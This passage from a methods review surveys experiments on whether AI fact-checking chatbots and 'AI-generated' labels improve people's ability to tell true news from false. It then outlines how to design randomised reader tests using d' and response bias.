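Most people who consult an authenticity judge still make up their own minds, so a discerning judge doesn't guarantee that its readers will be discerning too. They may believe its mistakes and ignore its correct answers. They may read "unsure" as a hint, or take an "AI-generated" label to mean that the claim beside it is false. People's beliefs can differ from the verdict they read, just as AI agents sometimes act on notices they have rated as doubtful. To find out whether a judge helps, a tester has to measure the readers' own discernment with and without it.

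### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

The first clear case of a judge failing to help its readers involved ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 American adults the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half false, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

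Within each half, some people saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and some could click to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people.

| | "False" | Unsure | "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false headlines | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 true headlines | 4 | 13 | 3 |

If only "false" counts as a flag, ChatGPT's d' was about 2.0, so its verdicts contained useful information. But readers who saw them were no better at telling true from false. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 4.5 percentage points smaller than in the group with no fact-checks (confidence interval from 10.0 points smaller to 0.9 points larger). The result is consistent with some harm, no effect or a tiny benefit, but not with a larger benefit.

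The verdicts did change people's belief in particular headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The second result is fragile because it depends on only two headlines. ChatGPT often hedged by calling an event possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support.

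An "unsure" verdict was a sign that a headline was true in this test, since 13 of the 15 headlines that received it were true. Readers who had noticed this would have believed those 13 more, but belief in them did not change significantly.

The human fact-checks widened the gap by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. They were always correct and also included comments on whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues added this group in 2024, a year after the others, so the comparison is weaker than if all the groups had been randomised at the same time. The result still suggests that people will believe true news more if a fact-check clearly labels it as true.

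### Newer chatbots

Newer chatbots that can search the web help on average, but their mistakes still mislead people. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and rate it again. Each chatbot had either left-leaning or right-leaning instructions and news sources. Participants used both kinds of chatbot in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

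| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as correctly calling it true raised trust. Ignoring "unverifiable" verdicts, a chatbot must therefore judge just over half of the true headlines correctly to raise average trust in them. These chatbots judged 80 to 91 per cent correctly, while the ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested called only three of 20 true headlines true and four false. That gap probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

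The earlier result for "unsure" did not replicate. In both experiments, trust in false headlines fell after an "unverifiable" verdict, while trust in true headlines rose in one and fell in the other. Some of these changes were not statistically significant.

The benefits may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites, so the answer was often already online, and they told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from a second look, or from people thinking the researchers expected them to change their minds.

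The chatbots' politics made little difference overall. In the first experiment, however, people who saw the chatbot as politically distant gained less trust in true headlines that were also far from their own politics.

X users can ask Grok or Perplexity to fact-check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. In its experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-checks, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. A test that hides the judge's name could therefore give misleading results for a judge whose name users will see.

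On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0 per cent of the time. So some of Grok's apparent errors must be on posts that the fact-checkers disagree about. A tester measuring the effect of wrong verdicts should leave those posts out of the main score.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

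A reader who does better with a judge's help may not have learned anything. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, a study at the MIT Media Lab, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, people judged two real and two fake news items, each a headline with a picture. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

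Accuracy across real and fake items combined rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the conversations. However, Conner-Simons, in the Media Lab's own article, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes this as a 21 per cent improvement in detecting fake news.

By week 4, accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. Rani and colleagues scored real and fake items separately and found that accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

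People therefore became less discerning and more inclined to answer "real", whereas many players of the Bad News game became more suspicious. If the false alarm rate stays the same, c rises by half as much as d' falls. For example, if people caught 75 per cent of fakes at first and 49 per cent four weeks later, their d' would fall by 0.7 and their c would rise by 0.35.

It is less clear that the chatbot caused the decline. Every participant used it, so boredom, growing carelessness or harder items in the later sessions could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. If the chatbot had done lasting damage to people's skills, we would expect a clearer fall. The evidence against lasting learning is stronger, since accuracy at the start of the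 sessions showed no sign of sustained improvement.

The 21-point gain also probably overstates how much the chatbot would help in ordinary use. Before the study, Rani and colleagues removed six of the 55 items because the chatbot had misjudged them. When participants began a conversation with a wrong answer, they changed it 81 per cent of the time. If the six items had stayed in, the chatbot might have talked some people out of right answers.

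Some kinds of chatbot conversation may teach people more than others. People whose chatbot asked them guiding questions did somewhat better on fakes afterwards. But this was one of many correlations that Rani and colleagues checked, and it was only just significant (p = 0.047). A randomised comparison between a chatbot that asks questions and one that gives answers would be a better test.

### "AI-generated" labels on true content

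A correct AI label can still make readers doubt something true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People assumed AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

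Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Half of them also saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1 per cent of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but not support for it.

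Not every experiment has found that labels have an effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, and labels made no significant difference to how accurate they thought it was. But the AI label credited the message to an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for a tester, because it varied whether the picture was AI-generated separately from whether the claim was true. In the experiment, 1,354 people from the EU and US judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the images.

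The table compares the group without labels with the average of the two labelled groups. The percentages are estimates for a typical person and post, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Post | Correct answers without labels | Correct answers with labels |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 87% |
| True claim, real photo | 35% | 36% |
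| False claim, real photo | 72% | 68% |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but also made them more likely to doubt true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with real photos. Labels had no significant effect on belief in true claims with real photos. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true.

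Participants' average d' for telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a very small drop that was only just significant (p = 0.046). Response bias without labels was 0.47 toward "false" (−0.47 in the convention used here), and adding labels did not change it significantly.

The size of any harm depends on how often AI images accompany true claims. In this experiment, half of them did, so the label carried no information about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to create the true posts with AI images by rewriting the false captions those images had circulated with. If most realistic AI images in someone's feed accompany false claims, relying on the label could help that person judge those claims, but it wouldn't protect them from misleading captions on real photos.

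The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms, the wrong labels that contribute to the liar's dividend. Each person in the group with wrong labels saw only four real photos labelled as AI, and that group's accuracy on posts with real photos did not differ significantly from that of the group with correct labels.

People can be wrong about what they noticed, so asking them can't replace measuring their answers. In the group where every label was correct, 49 per cent said they had the impression that some real photos were wrongly labelled.

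### How to run a test on readers

The tester should randomly assign readers to see no verdict, the judge's verdict or a correct verdict, all on the same items. Letting people choose whether to see verdicts would give misleading results. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's fact-checks optional, people believed false headlines 29 points more often when they had opened a correct fact-check than when they hadn't. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this, since people may have opened them for headlines they already believed.

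The correct verdicts need the same layout, length and style as the judge's. Otherwise, readers might do better with the correct verdicts because they are written more clearly, as could have happened with the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment.

Each reader should see equal numbers of true and false items, or of genuine and fake items if the question is about origin. The tester then calculates the readers' d' and c from their answers, using the same correction for extreme rates as for a judge.

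| Group | Fakes that readers call fake | Genuine items that readers call fake | Readers' d' | Readers' c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| The judge's verdict | 80% | 45% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| A correct verdict | 85% | 15% | 2.1 | 0 |

Readers catch many more fakes with this judge, but mostly because it makes them more suspicious. The last row shows that they would do much better with more accurate verdicts, so the developers should work on the judge. If correct verdicts had hardly helped either, the problem would be that readers ignored or misunderstood them, and a more accurate judge would make little difference until that changed.

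The test should include the judge's mistakes at their natural rate. A judge that is wrong on 10 per cent of items will give each reader only about four wrong verdicts in 40, so it is better to draw each reader's 40 items at random from a pool of several hundred. The results for wrong verdicts will then depend on dozens of different items instead of the same few.

The tester should report separate results for items the judge got right, got wrong and was unsure about, and divide each group into fake and genuine items. Each result should be compared with that of readers who saw the same items without a verdict. Items the judge gets wrong are often harder for people too, so comparing readers' results on those items with their results on the rest of the test would exaggerate the harm done by wrong verdicts.

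*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. It treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If nobody recorded the readers' first answers, the tester can estimate both rates from the group that saw no verdicts.

Suppose that, on items the judge gets right, 60 per cent of readers answer correctly without a verdict and 80 per cent with one. The verdict corrects half of the 40 per cent who would otherwise be wrong, so the hit rate is 50 per cent. Suppose also that, on items the judge gets wrong, correct answers fall from 70 to 49 per cent. The verdict misleads 21 of the 70 per cent who would otherwise be right, so the false alarm rate is 30 per cent. The readers' d' for using advice is z(0.5) − z(0.3), or about 0.5. Readers who followed right and wrong verdicts equally often would score 0, however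 accurate the judge was.

Some weeks later, all three groups should judge new items without seeing any verdicts. The group that never saw a verdict shows how much scores change through practice or boredom, which the Media Lab study couldn't measure. Half the readers should get the two sets of items in the opposite order, as in Seabrooke and colleagues' test of the Bad News game.

Such a test needs a fairly large sample. In the label experiment, individual d' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75. With that much variation, a tester needs about 220 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in average d', and about 2,450 to detect the 0.06 difference found for labels. The later test will need extra recruits to allow for people who leave. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people and could use the results of 67. At that rate, a tester would have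 to recruit about 345 people for each group to end up with 220.
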